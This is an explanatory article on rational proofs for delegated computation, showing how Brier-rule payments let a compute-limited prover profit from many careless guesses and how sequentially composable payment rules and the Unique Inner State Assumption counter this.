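# Why a prover paid per answer may prefer many careless answers, and which payment rules prevent it

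## What is a rational proof, and what does it promise?

A rational proof is a way to buy the result of a computation from someone the buyer has no reason to trust. The buyer makes a small random check and sets the payment with a formula under which the correct answer earns the most on average. The buyer does not redo the computation and usually cannot tell whether the answer is right. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced the idea, which combines complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, with the economics of incentives.

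Rational proofs are meant for delegated computation. A weak client, such as a phone or a small firm, has an input x and wants the value f(x) of a function it cannot compute. A strong server does the computation and sends back an answer y. Azar's doctoral thesis, *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (2014), mentions cloud computing and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, by Campanelli and Datta, gives the case in which x is a dataset, f is a machine learning algorithm and y is the trained model. The party that computes the answer and is paid for it is the prover, and the party that delegates the task, makes a quick check and pays is the verifier. Much of the literature calls them Merlin and Arthur. The verifier may be unable to tell a wrong y from a right one, and recomputing f(x) would defeat the purpose of delegating.

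### Catching a false answer, or paying less for it

An earlier remedy is the interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. It is a conversation in which the verifier questions the prover and accepts a very small probability of being convinced of something false. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, state the usual guarantee that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and that no prover, however powerful, can make it accept a false one with probability above 1/3. The verifier can bring both kinds of error arbitrarily close to zero by repeating the conversation many times and going with the majority.

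An interactive proof can be turned into a payment scheme. In Azar's example, the verifier promises a thousand dollars for a convincing proof and nothing otherwise. Musatov and Potapov (2023) remark in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* that a rational prover makes a difference to how many rounds the two parties need and how much data they exchange, though at first glance it changes little because such a payment scheme already exists.

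It also shows up in how much the verifier has to read. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, designed interactive proofs that let the verifier check a delegated computation in time nearly proportional to the length of the input. That is still a lot of work for a large database, but under the classical guarantee the verifier cannot in general read less. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, explain why using parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Suppose a verifier reads a small random part of the string and accepts a correct claim that the number is odd. If a single bit is flipped, the claim becomes false, but the verifier most likely doesn't read that bit, and a prover that sends the same messages as before then convinces it again.

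In a rational proof, the prover earns less on average for a false claim than it would have earned with the truth. The verifier doesn't try to catch the false claim and may well accept it. Azar told MIT News, in *Algorithmic incentives*, that a cheat gets caught in the classical model, while in the new one "if you cheat, you get less money."

The same article illustrates the mechanism with a party. There are 20 possible guests, so there are 1,048,576 possible guest lists, and a set of conditions governs who may come with whom. The verifier wants to know how many lists satisfy the conditions but has no time to test them all. So it offers a lottery ticket that pays $1,048,576 if a list drawn at random satisfies the conditions. If a prover knows that 300 lists do, the ticket is worth exactly $300 to it, and a bid of $300 reveals the count. A lone bidder would try to offer less than the ticket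 is worth. The actual protocols avoid that problem by replacing the bid with a payment formula under which the prover earns the most by stating the exact odds.

### The definition and the reward gap

A rational proof for a function f consists of a protocol between a prover and a verifier, together with a reward. The verifier computes the reward, a non-negative sum, from the messages and its own random choices. The honest prover carries out the whole computation and reports its result. Two conditions must hold for every input x.

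1. A verifier that deals with the honest prover always ends up with the correct value f(x).
2. No other prover has a higher expected reward than the honest prover, where the expectation averages over the random choices of both parties.

Taken literally, condition 2 lets in a useless protocol, because a verifier that pays one dollar for any answer whatever also satisfies it. Azar and Micali's own definition of 2012 is stricter, and requires every wrong answer to earn less than the correct one. How much less is the quantity that matters in practice. The reward gap is the smallest expected loss, measured against the honest prover, of any prover that always reports a wrong answer. (Chen and colleagues work with its inverse, the "utility gap", so that in their paper a small number is the good case.)

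Most provers worth worrying about are wrong only some of the time, and the reward gap covers them as well. Write R for the honest prover's expected reward, Δ for the reward gap and e for the probability that some other prover reports a wrong answer. When that prover is right, it can expect at most R, since nothing earns more than honesty. When it is wrong, it does no better than a prover that is always wrong, so it can expect at most R − Δ. Weighting the two cases gives

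(1 − e) · R + e · (R − Δ) = R − eΔ,

and the prover loses at least e times the gap. The inequality is just as useful backwards: a prover that gives up no more than some amount L in expected reward is wrong with probability at most L/Δ. With a large gap, then, even a prover that shrugs off small losses will rarely be wrong.

### Counting bits by Brier's rule

The simplest protocol comes from the follow-up paper, *Super-efficient rational proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2013), and Azar's thesis explains it at length. The verifier has access to n bits and wants to know how many are 1. The count also determines whether at least k bits are 1, which is what a threshold gate computes, and Azar and Micali build larger circuits out of these gates. The protocol has three steps.

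1. The prover announces a count m, which amounts to announcing the fraction q = m/n.
2. The verifier picks one of the n positions at random and reads the bit there.
3. The verifier pays 2q(2 − q) if the bit is 1 and 2(1 − q²) if the bit is 0.

The announced fraction works as a forecast because it is the probability that a randomly chosen bit is 1. A scoring rule is a formula that pays for a stated probability according to what then happens, and this one is Brier's rule, from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. Its original form ranges from −2 to 0. Azar and Micali add 2 so that the prover never owes anything and the verifier never pays more than 2. They don't use another well-known rule, which pays the logarithm of the stated probability, because it has no lower limit and a forecaster could owe an arbitrarily large amount.

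Let p be the true fraction of 1s. The verifier reads a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

p · 2q(2 − q) + (1 − p) · 2(1 − q²) = 2 − 2p + 4pq − 2q² = 2(1 − p + p²) − 2(p − q)².

The prover cannot change 2(1 − p + p²), which depends only on the input. The remaining term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. The expected reward is therefore highest when the prover announces the true fraction p, and announcing q instead lowers it by 2(p − q)². Since counts are whole numbers, a wrong q differs from p by at least 1/n, so it lowers the expected reward by at least 2/n², which is the reward gap.

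The squares in the formula are essential. Suppose the verifier paid simply q for a 1 and 1 − q for a 0. With 60 ones among 100 bits, the true announcement would then earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while an announcement of 100 would earn 0.6, and every prover would exaggerate. Under Brier's rule the same input gives these figures:

| Announced count | Payment if the bit is 1 | Payment if the bit is 0 | Expected reward | Expected loss |
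|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.02 |
| 60 (true) | 1.68 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 0 |
| 61 | 1.6958 | 1.2558 | 1.5198 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.32 |

A prover's expected loss is large for a gross error but almost zero for a small one. If the true count is 60 and n = 100, a prover that announces 61 loses an average of 0.0002, the reward gap, out of an expected payment of 1.52. In 60 draws out of 100, the verifier reads a 1 and pays this prover 0.0158 more than it would pay an honest one. In the other 40 it pays 0.0242 less, which brings the average below the honest prover's. The guarantee therefore holds only on average, and a single payment is very weak evidence about whether the prover told the truth.

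In the parity problem above, a verifier that learns the count also learns the parity, after reading only one bit out of a hundred. It still cannot rule out a false parity, as the classical argument shows. But a false parity requires a false count, and any false count lowers the prover's expected payment by at least 0.0002.

A prover may not care about a gap of 0.0002. Chen and colleagues count this among the main barriers to practical use, because honesty may earn the prover less than one extra cent, and the theory assumes that so small a sum decides what the prover does. The verifier can widen the gap by multiplying every payment by a constant. Azar uses the factor 1000n², which makes any lie cost the prover at least $1000. For n = 100 the factor is ten million, so the largest possible payment for counting a hundred bits becomes $20 million. Scaling doesn't change the ratio of the gap to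 the largest possible payment, here 1/n², so that ratio is the better measure of a protocol's strength.

### How far the method reaches

The 2012 protocol has the same form but a much harder task. The prover states how many of the 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false to n variables satisfy a given logical formula (the party is a small case), the verifier tests one random assignment, and Brier's rule determines the payment. The prover needs to send only one message. Azar and Micali extended this to every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, and showed that with any constant number of rounds, rational proofs cover exactly the counting hierarchy, a tower of problem classes built from such counts. Under standard assumptions, classical proofs with a constant number of rounds cannot cover the whole hierarchy. If the number of rounds may grow with the input,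 both kinds of proof cover the same problems.

These results show what is possible in principle, because the reward gap can be tiny. With 2ⁿ positions instead of n, the gap shrinks to 2/4ⁿ. For the party with 20 guests, a count that is off by one costs the prover less than two trillionths of a dollar when the top payment is two dollars.

The 2013 work turned to easier problems, partly to avoid such tiny losses. Its main construction handles circuits of threshold gates stacked in d layers. The prover first announces what fraction of the top gate's inputs are 1. The verifier then picks one of those inputs at random. That input is itself the output of a gate one layer down, so the verifier asks the prover for its value by the same method, and continues down the layers until it reaches a bit it can read itself. The prover could lie about a lower gate to make its forecast for the upper gate look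 accurate. Azar prevents this by shrinking the payment for the upper forecast until the most a prover could gain there is less than the least it would lose below. In each round the verifier needs only a number of steps proportional to log n, and for a constant number of layers the loss from a lie is no longer exponentially small. The loss still falls quickly with depth, since the budget needed to make every lie lose the prover at least $1000 grows like n to the power 2d.

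Later authors have added more provers or limited the prover's computing power. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which studies games between AI models acting as prover and verifier, lists "neural rational proofs" as a subject for future research.

### What the promise covers

Rational proofs appeal to users because the verifier reads only a few bits of the input and the prover needs no deposit, since payments are never negative. The prover also does little beyond the computation itself, whereas Campanelli and Datta put the typical overhead of cryptographic proofs at a factor of a thousand or more. But the verifier must trust that the prover wants money and reasons well about averages, and the prover must trust the verifier to draw its random position fairly and then pay.

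The promise concerns one task at a time and compares rewards before the prover's costs are subtracted. In the table, a prover that announces 50 without reading any bits receives 1.50 for certain, while the honest prover can expect 1.52 but has to read all hundred bits. Azar recognized that if every step of the computation costs a dollar, a default answer such as 0 may leave the prover with more than the correct answer does, so the verifier has to scale up the rewards until a wrong answer loses more than the whole computation costs. This works for a single task but fails when the prover has many tasks waiting and can use the time it saves to answer the next one.

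## Why can many careless answers earn more than one correct answer?

A prover that pays for its own computation cares about profit, its reward minus its computing costs. On the input with 60 ones among 100 bits, counting the ones earns only 0.02 more than answering 50 without reading any bits. If reading each bit costs one unit of the currency the verifier pays in, counting costs 100 units.

### Paying enough for a single task

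Write R and C for the honest prover's expected reward and cost, and r and c for those of a prover that gives a careless answer, one that follows little or none of the required computation. Honesty yields at least as much profit if R − C is no smaller than r − c, which is the same as

R − r ≥ C − c.

The left side is the reward that carelessness loses, and the right side is the computation it saves. The verifier has no influence on the right side, but it can scale up its payments, as Azar proposed. If it multiplies them all by a number M, the left side becomes M(R − r). A prover that always reports a wrong answer gives up at least the reward gap Δ, and it can save at most the entire honest cost C. Honesty is therefore sure to be at least as profitable once

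M ≥ C/Δ.

*Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) applies this to the counting protocol, where the honest cost is n. With a gap of 2/n², the multiplier is n³/2, or 500,000 for n = 100. (The paper's example prints the gap as n², but its own formula for the loss gives 2/n².) If the true count is 60, a prover that announces 61 loses 100 units on average, which equals the cost of an honest count. A prover that announces 50 without reading the input loses 10,000 units on average to save 99.

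This is expensive for the verifier, whose largest possible payment is now a million units, ten thousand times the cost of the count. If a unit is a millionth of a dollar, the prover spends a hundredth of a cent and receives up to a dollar, which a verifier might accept. But for the party with 20 guests, testing all 1,048,576 guest lists costs about a dollar at the same price per test. The reward gap is 2/4²⁰, and the formula gives a top payment of more than a trillion dollars. Payments in cloud computing have to offset the provider's computing costs, as Chen and colleagues note, so much of the literature asks for a "noticeable" gap, one that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in the length of the input. The total payment then stays polynomial too, as Campanelli and Gennaro (2017) explain in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*.

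The verifier needs a larger multiplier to deter provers that are wrong only some of the time. A prover that reports a wrong answer with probability e loses at least eMΔ and saves at most C, so it can gain only if e is below C/(MΔ). At M = 500,000 that bound is 1, which rules out only a prover that is always wrong. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the verifier has to multiply by 50 million, which raises the top payment for counting a hundred bits to $100. Still, for a single task, a verifier with enough money can in principle make honesty more profitable than any error rate above the one it is willing to tolerate.

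### One count against a hundred guesses

The calculation assumes that the computation a careless prover saves is worth only its price. It can be worth more to a prover with other tasks waiting. In their 2017 paper, Campanelli and Gennaro had volunteer computing in mind, where people lend the idle time of their home computers to projects such as SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilizations, and earn points for finished tasks. The paper describes provers that compete to solve as many tasks as possible, each with a fixed compute budget, which is the total computation a prover can use across all its tasks.

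The counterexample uses the counting protocol. A prover faces n inputs of n bits each and has a compute budget of n, enough to read one input completely. The honest prover uses all of it to read one input and announces the true fraction p of 1s. Its expected reward is 2(1 − p + p²), which is 1.5 if half the bits are 1s and 2 if all the bits are the same.

A careless prover picks a count at random from 0 to n, with equal chances, and announces it. This costs about one unit, because the prover never looks at the input. An announced fraction q earns 2 − 2p + 4pq − 2q² on average. Random fractions average 1/2, so the term 4pq averages 2p and cancels the −2p. The average of q² is (2n + 1)/(6n). What remains is an expected reward of

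2 − (2n + 1)/(3n),

and the true fraction p has dropped out. For n = 100 a random count earns 1.33 on every input, however the bits fall, so the verifier gains nothing by choosing its inputs cleverly.

For any n above 1, a random answer earns more than 1 on average, while an honest answer never earns more than 2. Two random answers therefore earn more on average than one honest answer, and they take two units of work instead of n. If work is measured in time, as Campanelli and Gennaro remark in a footnote, a careless prover can answer up to n tasks while an honest prover answers one. With n = 100, the careless prover earns 133 on average, and the honest prover earns at most 2.

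A careless prover can do better than announcing random counts by always announcing exactly half. This earns 1.5 on every input, whichever bit the verifier reads, so a hundred such answers earn 150. An honest prover's payment usually depends on which bit is drawn, which gives a prover that dislikes risk another reason to prefer announcing half.

Campanelli and Gennaro attribute the problem to how slowly rewards under scoring rules fall as the announcement moves away from the truth. On the input with 60 ones, even the worst possible announcement, 0, earns 0.80, so two such answers earn more than one correct answer does. According to the 2017 paper, every scoring-rule protocol that Azar and Micali and their successors had proposed by then has this weakness.

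### Why a larger multiplier stops working

A multiplier of 500,000 makes honesty pay on one task. With many tasks waiting it has no effect on the choice between a budget full of honest answers and a budget full of careless ones. A compute budget B buys B/C honest answers or B/c careless ones, and their total rewards are

M · R · B/C and M · r · B/c.

Both totals are multiplied by M, so the larger one stays larger whatever M is. If every input has 60 ones, an honest prover earns 0.0152 per unit of computation and a prover that announces half earns 1.5. Multiplying both figures by 500,000 gives 7,600 and 750,000.

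The single-task condition is still true, but its cost term has changed. Earlier, counting took the prover 99 units more than guessing, and each unit was worth one unit of money. Now those 99 units would be enough for 99 more guesses, which would earn 1.5M each. Counting therefore gains the prover 0.02M in reward and forgoes 148.5M. Doubling the payments doubles both the gain from a correct answer and the value of the time it takes up.

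On a single task, the prover compares the profit from each answer, and scaling up the rewards can make the honest answer more profitable. With a fixed computing budget and no shortage of tasks, the prover instead compares rewards per unit of computation. Scaling doesn't change that comparison because the ratio of the rewards stays the same, and in delegated computation an honest answer usually takes vastly more work than a guess. Under Brier's rule as Azar and Micali use it, an honest answer earns at most 2 and announcing a probability of one half earns 1.5, so honesty earns at most a third more. The honest answer could earn more per unit of computation only if it took less than a third more computation than a guess, and nobody would delegate a task that easy.

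### How many tasks it takes

The counterexample compares two pure strategies, but a prover can also compute some answers and guess the rest. Suppose it has N tasks on offer and a fixed compute budget B. Suppose also that M is large enough to make honesty worthwhile on a task considered alone, so the prover always has a reason to use spare computation. Finally, suppose careless answers earn more per unit of computation, as they do here.

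If N is at most B/C, the prover can compute every answer, and it does. Beyond that point it does best to set aside a guess for every task, which costs Nc in all, and then to spend the remaining B − Nc on replacing guesses with honest answers. Each replacement costs C − c, so the number of honest answers is

(B − Nc)/(C − c).

This holds when N is between B/C and B/c. Once N reaches B/c, the guesses use up the whole budget and no honest answer is left.

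With B = 1,000, C = 100 and c = 1, the prover can give ten honest answers or a thousand guesses. In the table, every input has 60 ones and every guess is 50. The table rounds the number of honest answers down to a whole number and lists rewards before multiplication by M.

| Tasks on offer | Honest answers | Careless answers | Total reward | Total reward of a prover that never guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
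| 10 | 10 | 0 | 15.20 | 15.20 |
| 20 | 9 | 11 | 30.18 | 15.20 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 | 150.18 | 15.20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500.00 | 15.20 |

With eleven tasks, the prover already earns more by guessing. It can compute ten answers and skip one task for 15.20, or compute nine and guess two for 16.68. As more tasks are added, the number of honest answers falls slowly, because each additional task reduces the budget for honest work by only 1/99 of an answer. The share of correct answers falls much faster, from 100 percent at ten tasks to 45 percent at twenty and 9 percent at a hundred, and the verifier doesn't know which nine are correct.

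In the middle rows, the multiplier M does affect whether the prover uses its spare budget. At a hundred tasks, a prover that guesses everything earns 150.00, and replacing nine guesses with honest answers adds only 0.18 for 891 more units of computation. With M = 1, a prover that could save electricity by switching off its machine would probably not bother. With M = 500,000, the 0.18 becomes 90,000, and the prover does the counting. High payments can thus get a prover to spend spare computation on honest work, but they can't make it give up the other 91 guesses.

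A verifier could offer at most B/C tasks at a time, but it would need to know how fast the prover is and be the prover's only customer. If ten verifiers each offer ten tasks, each stays within the limit, but the prover still has a hundred tasks available. Watching for suspiciously fast answers doesn't help much either, since the prover can hold back a guess for as long as an honest count would take and guess at other verifiers' tasks in the meantime.

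### Can the prover simply buy more computation?

Compute budgets, however, are rarely fixed. Cloud companies rent out machines by the hour, so a prover with profitable work can rent another. If it can buy as much computation as it wants at a constant price, it can again decide each task separately. It computes the answer whenever M(R − r) exceeds the price of the extra computation, so a large enough M keeps it honest.

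In the row with a hundred tasks, each additional unit of computation lets the prover replace some guesswork with honest work, which raises its total reward by M(R − r)/(C − c). At M = 500,000, this is about 101 units of money for computation that costs one. The prover should therefore keep buying computation until it has the 10,000 units that a hundred honest answers require. The number of tasks then limits its earnings, so it wants to earn as much as possible from each one.

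The objection therefore holds if the prover can get enough computation for every available task, in time, at a price below that figure. A company that sells computing services and has idle machines meets this condition fairly well. A volunteer with one home computer doesn't, and neither does a company whose machines are all busy and whose next delivery of chips is months away. A deadline has the same effect as a shortage, because computation that arrives late is useless.

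Competition between provers can also defeat the objection. Suppose the verifier posts tasks for anyone to take and pays whoever answers first. Extra machines may speed up a count, but it will still rarely finish before a guess, so the honest prover will almost always lose the task. If provers can reserve a task before working on it, speed matters less and buying more computation helps again. Whether provers still have an incentive to guess therefore depends partly on how the verifier hands out tasks, which the definition of a rational proof does not specify.

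Renting helps only if the prover can rent enough. A prover with 10,000 tasks and a budget of 1,000 guesses at 1,000 of them. If it can rent only another 9,000, it guesses at all 10,000, and the verifiers still receive no honest answers.

### Choosing an algorithm and paying to run it

A general theory of such choices existed before Azar and Micali published the first rational proofs. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe an agent that chooses an algorithm instead of an action. Its utility depends on the algorithm's output and on the resources the algorithm uses, such as time or memory. The agent has beliefs about the input, how long each algorithm will take and how likely the output is to be right. Given these beliefs, it picks the algorithm with the highest expected utility. Halpern and Pass trace the basic idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote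 in 1952 that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred".

In their main example, an agent is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer pays $1,000, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing pays $1. If the number is large, an agent without a computer may sensibly pass. In the formal version, the numbers are below 2⁴⁰, and an agent that meets a deadline of 2²⁰ steps gets a utility of 10 for a right answer and 1 for passing. If every number is equally likely, an algorithm that always outputs "not prime" has an expected utility close to 10, because fewer than 4 in 100 of these numbers are prime. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, answering without testing the number is no longer attractive. The agent's expected utility is then little more than 1, and learning of a fast and reliable test would raise that by almost 9.

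In this example, an algorithm that always outputs "prime" or one that always outputs "not prime" will be right for any particular number, and both take almost no computation, but the agent doesn't know which to pick. Halpern and Pass therefore distinguish an agent that chooses its algorithm before it sees the input from one that chooses afterwards. The distinction makes no difference when computation doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. Similarly, in the counting protocol, a prover that happens to announce the right count without reading the bits earns the full reward.

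This framework fits a prover with one counting task well. Besides counting everything or nothing, the prover can read 50 of the 100 bits, chosen at random, and announce twice the number of 1s it finds. On the input with 60 ones, this uses 50 units and lowers the expected reward by about 0.005 before multiplication.

| Algorithm | Cost | Expected profit at M = 5,000 | Expected profit at M = 500,000 | Expected reward per unit of cost at M = 5,000 |
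|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce 50 | 1 | 7,499 | 749,999 | 7,500 |
| Read 50 random bits and double the count | 50 | 7,526 | 757,526 | 152 |
| Count all 100 bits | 100 | 7,500 | 759,900 | 76 |

At the lower multiplier, the half-hearted count is the most profitable, and at the higher one the full count is, as the formula for M predicts. In the last column, where computation is scarce and tasks are plentiful, the order is the reverse of the one at M = 500,000, and no multiplier changes it. Halpern and Pass describe a close parallel to the half-hearted count, in which an agent guesses a hidden bit from a series of noisy signals and incurs a small penalty for each signal it processes. After a certain number of signals, the penalty for processing another exceeds its expected benefit, so the agent ignores the rest. They use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions.

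The table assumes that the prover knows all these averages. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a related work on games between such agents, points out that calculating probabilities also takes computation, possibly a lot of it. This again favors the blind answer, because a prover needs some idea of what the input looks like to decide whether 50 bits are enough, but it is certain to receive 1.5 for announcing half.

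The two halves of the argument correspond roughly to two traditions in economics. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) contrast models that charge an agent for computing, which go back to Ariel Rubinstein, with models that limit how much it can compute, which go back to Abraham Neyman. The multiplier M fits the first tradition, and the counterexample fits the second. The match is loose because Neyman's tradition usually limits how many internal states an agent can have, while the prover's limit is on total work.

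Halpern and Pass treat only one-shot decisions and leave sequences of decisions for future work. Their framework could in principle treat a whole series of tasks as one decision, with a single algorithm dividing the budget among them, but they don't work this out. In 2017 Campanelli and Gennaro wrote that rational proofs with costly computation could be stated in this framework. They left open which realistic cost models would change the prover's strategy when tasks come in sequence.

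Halpern and Pass define the value of a computational speed-up as the increase in an agent's best expected utility when its machine runs faster by a given factor. With a hundred tasks on offer, a tenfold speed-up takes the prover with a budget of 1,000 from nine honest answers to a hundred and raises its total reward by 1.82M. With ten thousand tasks on offer, the same speed-up takes it from one thousand guesses to ten thousand and raises its total reward by 13,500M. The speed-up is worth more than seven thousand times as much to the prover in the second case, even though it gives the verifiers no honest answers.

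## What must a payment rule satisfy so that haste does not pay?

A prover with a limited compute budget guesses because Brier's rule pays almost as much for a guess as for a full count. To remove this incentive, a payment rule must make the reward for an answer shrink along with the work done to produce it. Campanelli and Gennaro's 2015 paper defines this property as sequential composability, and their 2017 paper amends the definition.

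### The definition and a test for one task at a time

R and C are again the honest prover's expected reward and cost for one task. Consider another prover that spends c₁, c₂, …, cₖ on k tasks and expects the rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₖ. A rational proof is sequentially composable with tolerance α if

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ ≤ R + α whenever c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ C.

A prover may thus spread the computation required for one honest answer over as many tasks as it likes, but it earns at most α more than the honest prover. The inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the expected rewards are also averaged over them. The 2015 version allows any k, but in 2017 Campanelli and Gennaro added a cap K, so the inequality has to hold only for k up to K.

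Nobody can check every way of spreading a budget, but a condition on single tasks is sufficient. Suppose the verifier pays either the fixed sum R or nothing, and always pays R to the honest prover. The effort share g is the fraction of the honest cost that a prover spends on a task, so gᵢ = cᵢ/C on task i. The condition is that, for some small number ε,

chance of payment on task i ≤ gᵢ + ε.

The proof takes two lines. The expected reward on task i is R times the chance of payment, which is at most R(gᵢ + ε). Adding up k tasks gives

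r₁ + … + rₖ ≤ R(g₁ + … + gₖ) + kRε ≤ R + kRε,

because a prover that spends at most C in total has effort shares that add up to at most 1. The rule is therefore sequentially composable with tolerance kRε.

The same calculation works for larger budgets. A prover with enough computation for ten honest answers has effort shares adding up to at most 10, so it earns at most 10R + kRε. Apart from the kRε term, no prover earns more per unit of computation than the honest one. Under Brier's rule, by contrast, guessing earned more per unit of computation than honest work, whatever the multiplier.

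For rules with more than two possible payments, the 2015 paper replaces the chance of payment with the expected reward as a fraction of R. Brier's rule fails this version of the condition by a wide margin. Announcing half takes 1 percent of the work of counting a hundred bits and earns at least 75 percent of the honest reward, so ε would have to be at least 0.74. The single-task definition of a rational proof is still in use, however. Campanelli and colleagues built on it in 2024, and noted that a verifier can reuse the 2015 and 2017 protocols over many executions.

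### Why the number of tasks needs a cap

The term kRε comes mostly from lucky guesses. Suppose each answer is a three-digit code, all codes are equally likely, and a guess costs nothing. A guess is right one time in a thousand, so ε is 0.001. Ten guesses earn 0.01R on average, which hardly matters. A thousand earn as much as one honest answer, and a million earn a thousand times as much.

The excess grows in proportion to k without limit, so no fixed tolerance can cover every k, although the 2015 definition, taken literally, requires one to. With the cap, the tolerance becomes KRε, a fixed number.

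The protocol doesn't enforce K, so a prover can take on more than K tasks, but the guarantee then no longer applies. Since the prover may have other customers, it is safer for the verifier to choose a generous K and make ε small enough to match. If a prover might reach a billion tasks and the excess should stay below 0.1 percent of R, then ε has to be at most 10⁻¹², which is roughly the chance of guessing a random 40-bit string. The prover's computing budget can also limit the number of tasks, provided that even a guess takes some computation. If a guess takes 1 percent as much computation as an honest answer, the prover can make only a hundred guesses in place of each honest answer.

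### Composition inside a single task

The 2017 paper also contains a composition theorem, but it is about building one rational proof from two, not about whether haste pays. Suppose a verifier could handle a function f if it could ask one question of an oracle, an imaginary helper that always returns the correct value of another function h. The theorem lets the verifier ask the prover instead and use a rational proof for h to make the prover answer truthfully.

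As with the layers of Azar and Micali's circuits, a lie about h could pay off through the reward for f, and the remedy is again a discount. Campanelli and Gennaro multiply the payment for f by a factor d and add the full payment for h. Let b be the largest possible payment for f before the discount, and let Δf and Δh be the two reward gaps. They set d = Δh/(2b). A prover that makes a false claim about f then has two options:

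- If it answers the question about h correctly, it loses at least d · Δf on the payment for f.
- If it lies about h as well, it loses at least Δh on the payment for h. It can gain at most d · b = Δh/2 on the payment for f, so it still loses at least Δh/2 overall.

With one question the theorem covers two functions, and a designer can apply it repeatedly as long as the number of questions stays constant.

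One of Campanelli and Gennaro's applications is a randomized program, whose output can vary from run to run. The prover runs the program with many random strings, which a trusted party supplies, and reports how many runs accept the input. The verifier picks one run and asks the prover to prove that run's result.

This example also shows that the theorem falls far short of sequential composability. Suppose there are 100 runs and the verifier pays for the reported count by Brier's rule. A prover can announce 50 without running anything, then carry out only the run the verifier asks about. It does about 1 percent of the honest work, collects the full payment for that run, and earns at least three quarters of the honest payment for the count. The composition theorem still holds, because it compares rewards within one task and ignores the work involved. But when many such tasks are on offer, the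 prover has a strong incentive to keep announcing 50.

### Why the inputs have to be random

For any particular input, some prover has the right answer stored and can return it without computing it, so no payment rule could satisfy a definition that covered every prover and every input. When inputs are random, a stored answer rarely helps. If a prover has stored the counts for a million 100-bit strings, the chance that the next random string is one of them is less than one in 10²³.

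A prover can also reuse earlier work. If it has counted 60 ones in a string and the next string differs only in a known position, it can get the new count by reading one bit. Two strings of 100 independent random bits differ in about 50 places, so the old count doesn't help. Real tasks are often less varied. A verifier that sends in a sensor's readings every minute may be delegating nearly the same computation each time, and the guarantee applies only as far as the verifier's inputs resemble the random draws in the definition.

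Independent inputs don't prevent every kind of reuse, either. With known algorithms, multiplying one large matrix by a thousand independent random vectors takes less work if the prover handles the vectors together. In such cases C should be the average cost per task of doing the whole collection honestly. Otherwise, a prover that works efficiently will seem to earn too much.

### How much work does a right answer take?

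To use the condition on single tasks, a verifier needs some link between effort and correctness. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, supplied one. They studied a central authority, the "boss", that hands out jobs to untrusted contractors, as volunteer projects like SETI@home do, and they based their analysis on what they called the Unique Inner State Assumption. In the form that Campanelli and Gennaro later used, it concerns the answer itself. For random inputs, a prover with effort share g gives the right answer with probability at most

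g + (1 − g)ε.

A prover can always reach this figure by running the whole computation with probability g and otherwise guessing, which gives the right answer with probability ε. We assume that no other use of the same effort does better. On a graph of the chance of a right answer against the effort share, every strategy therefore lies on or below the straight line from ε at no effort to 1 at full effort.

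Counting satisfies the assumption if the bits are fair coin flips. The most common count among 100 bits is 50, which occurs 8 percent of the time, so ε is 0.08. A prover that has read 50 of the bits can give the exact count only 11 percent of the time, well below the line's limit of 54 percent. After 90 bits, it is right 25 percent of the time, and the limit is 91 percent. The prover can't reliably give the exact count until it has read nearly all the bits, which is what the verifier needs.

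Yes/no questions are much worse. If both answers are equally likely, a free guess is right half the time, so ε is 1/2 and two guesses earn as much as one honest answer. For many real questions, one answer is also much more likely than the other. Belenkiy and colleagues give two examples: a lazy contractor would say no when asked whether a radio recording contains signs of alien life, and yes when asked whether an electronic coin is valid. If 99 coins in 100 are valid, ε is 0.99.

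Requiring a long answer doesn't always stop haste from paying. Suppose a program looks for the shortest delivery route through 50 towns, which is hopeless to guess. In 90 percent of cases, it finds the best route in the first tenth of its running time and spends the rest ruling out shorter ones. A prover that stops after that tenth has an effort share of 0.1 and is right with probability 0.9, so ε would have to be about 0.89. If the verifier paid R for each correct route, ten short searches would take as much computation as one full search but earn 9R on average instead of R. The same problem arises with any computation whose early steps settle most cases, including an AI model whose accuracy rises quickly and then levels off as it reasons for longer.

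The original version of the assumption deals with both difficulties. It concerns the inner state, the complete record of the inputs and outputs of every elementary step. A prover may guess "yes", but it's unlikely to guess all the intermediate values that lead there. The full record would be far too long to send, so Belenkiy and colleagues have the prover return a hash of it, a short string that a fixed formula computes from the record. They treat the formula as a truly random function, so a prover without the record can only guess the string. With the 160-bit hash in their example, a guess has one chance in 2¹⁶⁰ of being right. In the route example, a prover that stops early can't produce the hash unless it can predict the rest of the record.

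One drawback of the hash is that the contractor has to follow the prescribed algorithm step by step, even if it knows a faster one that gives the same answer. If the algorithm makes random choices, the boss has to supply the random numbers, because otherwise two honest runs would produce different records. The hash also doesn't reduce the work of checking, since the boss has to repeat the whole job to know what the hash should be.

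### Recomputing one answer in a batch

The most direct check is for the verifier to compute f(x) itself and pay only if the prover's answer matches, though the verifier then doesn't need a prover. Under the assumption, the chance of payment with this rule is at most g + (1 − g)ε ≤ g + ε, so the condition holds.

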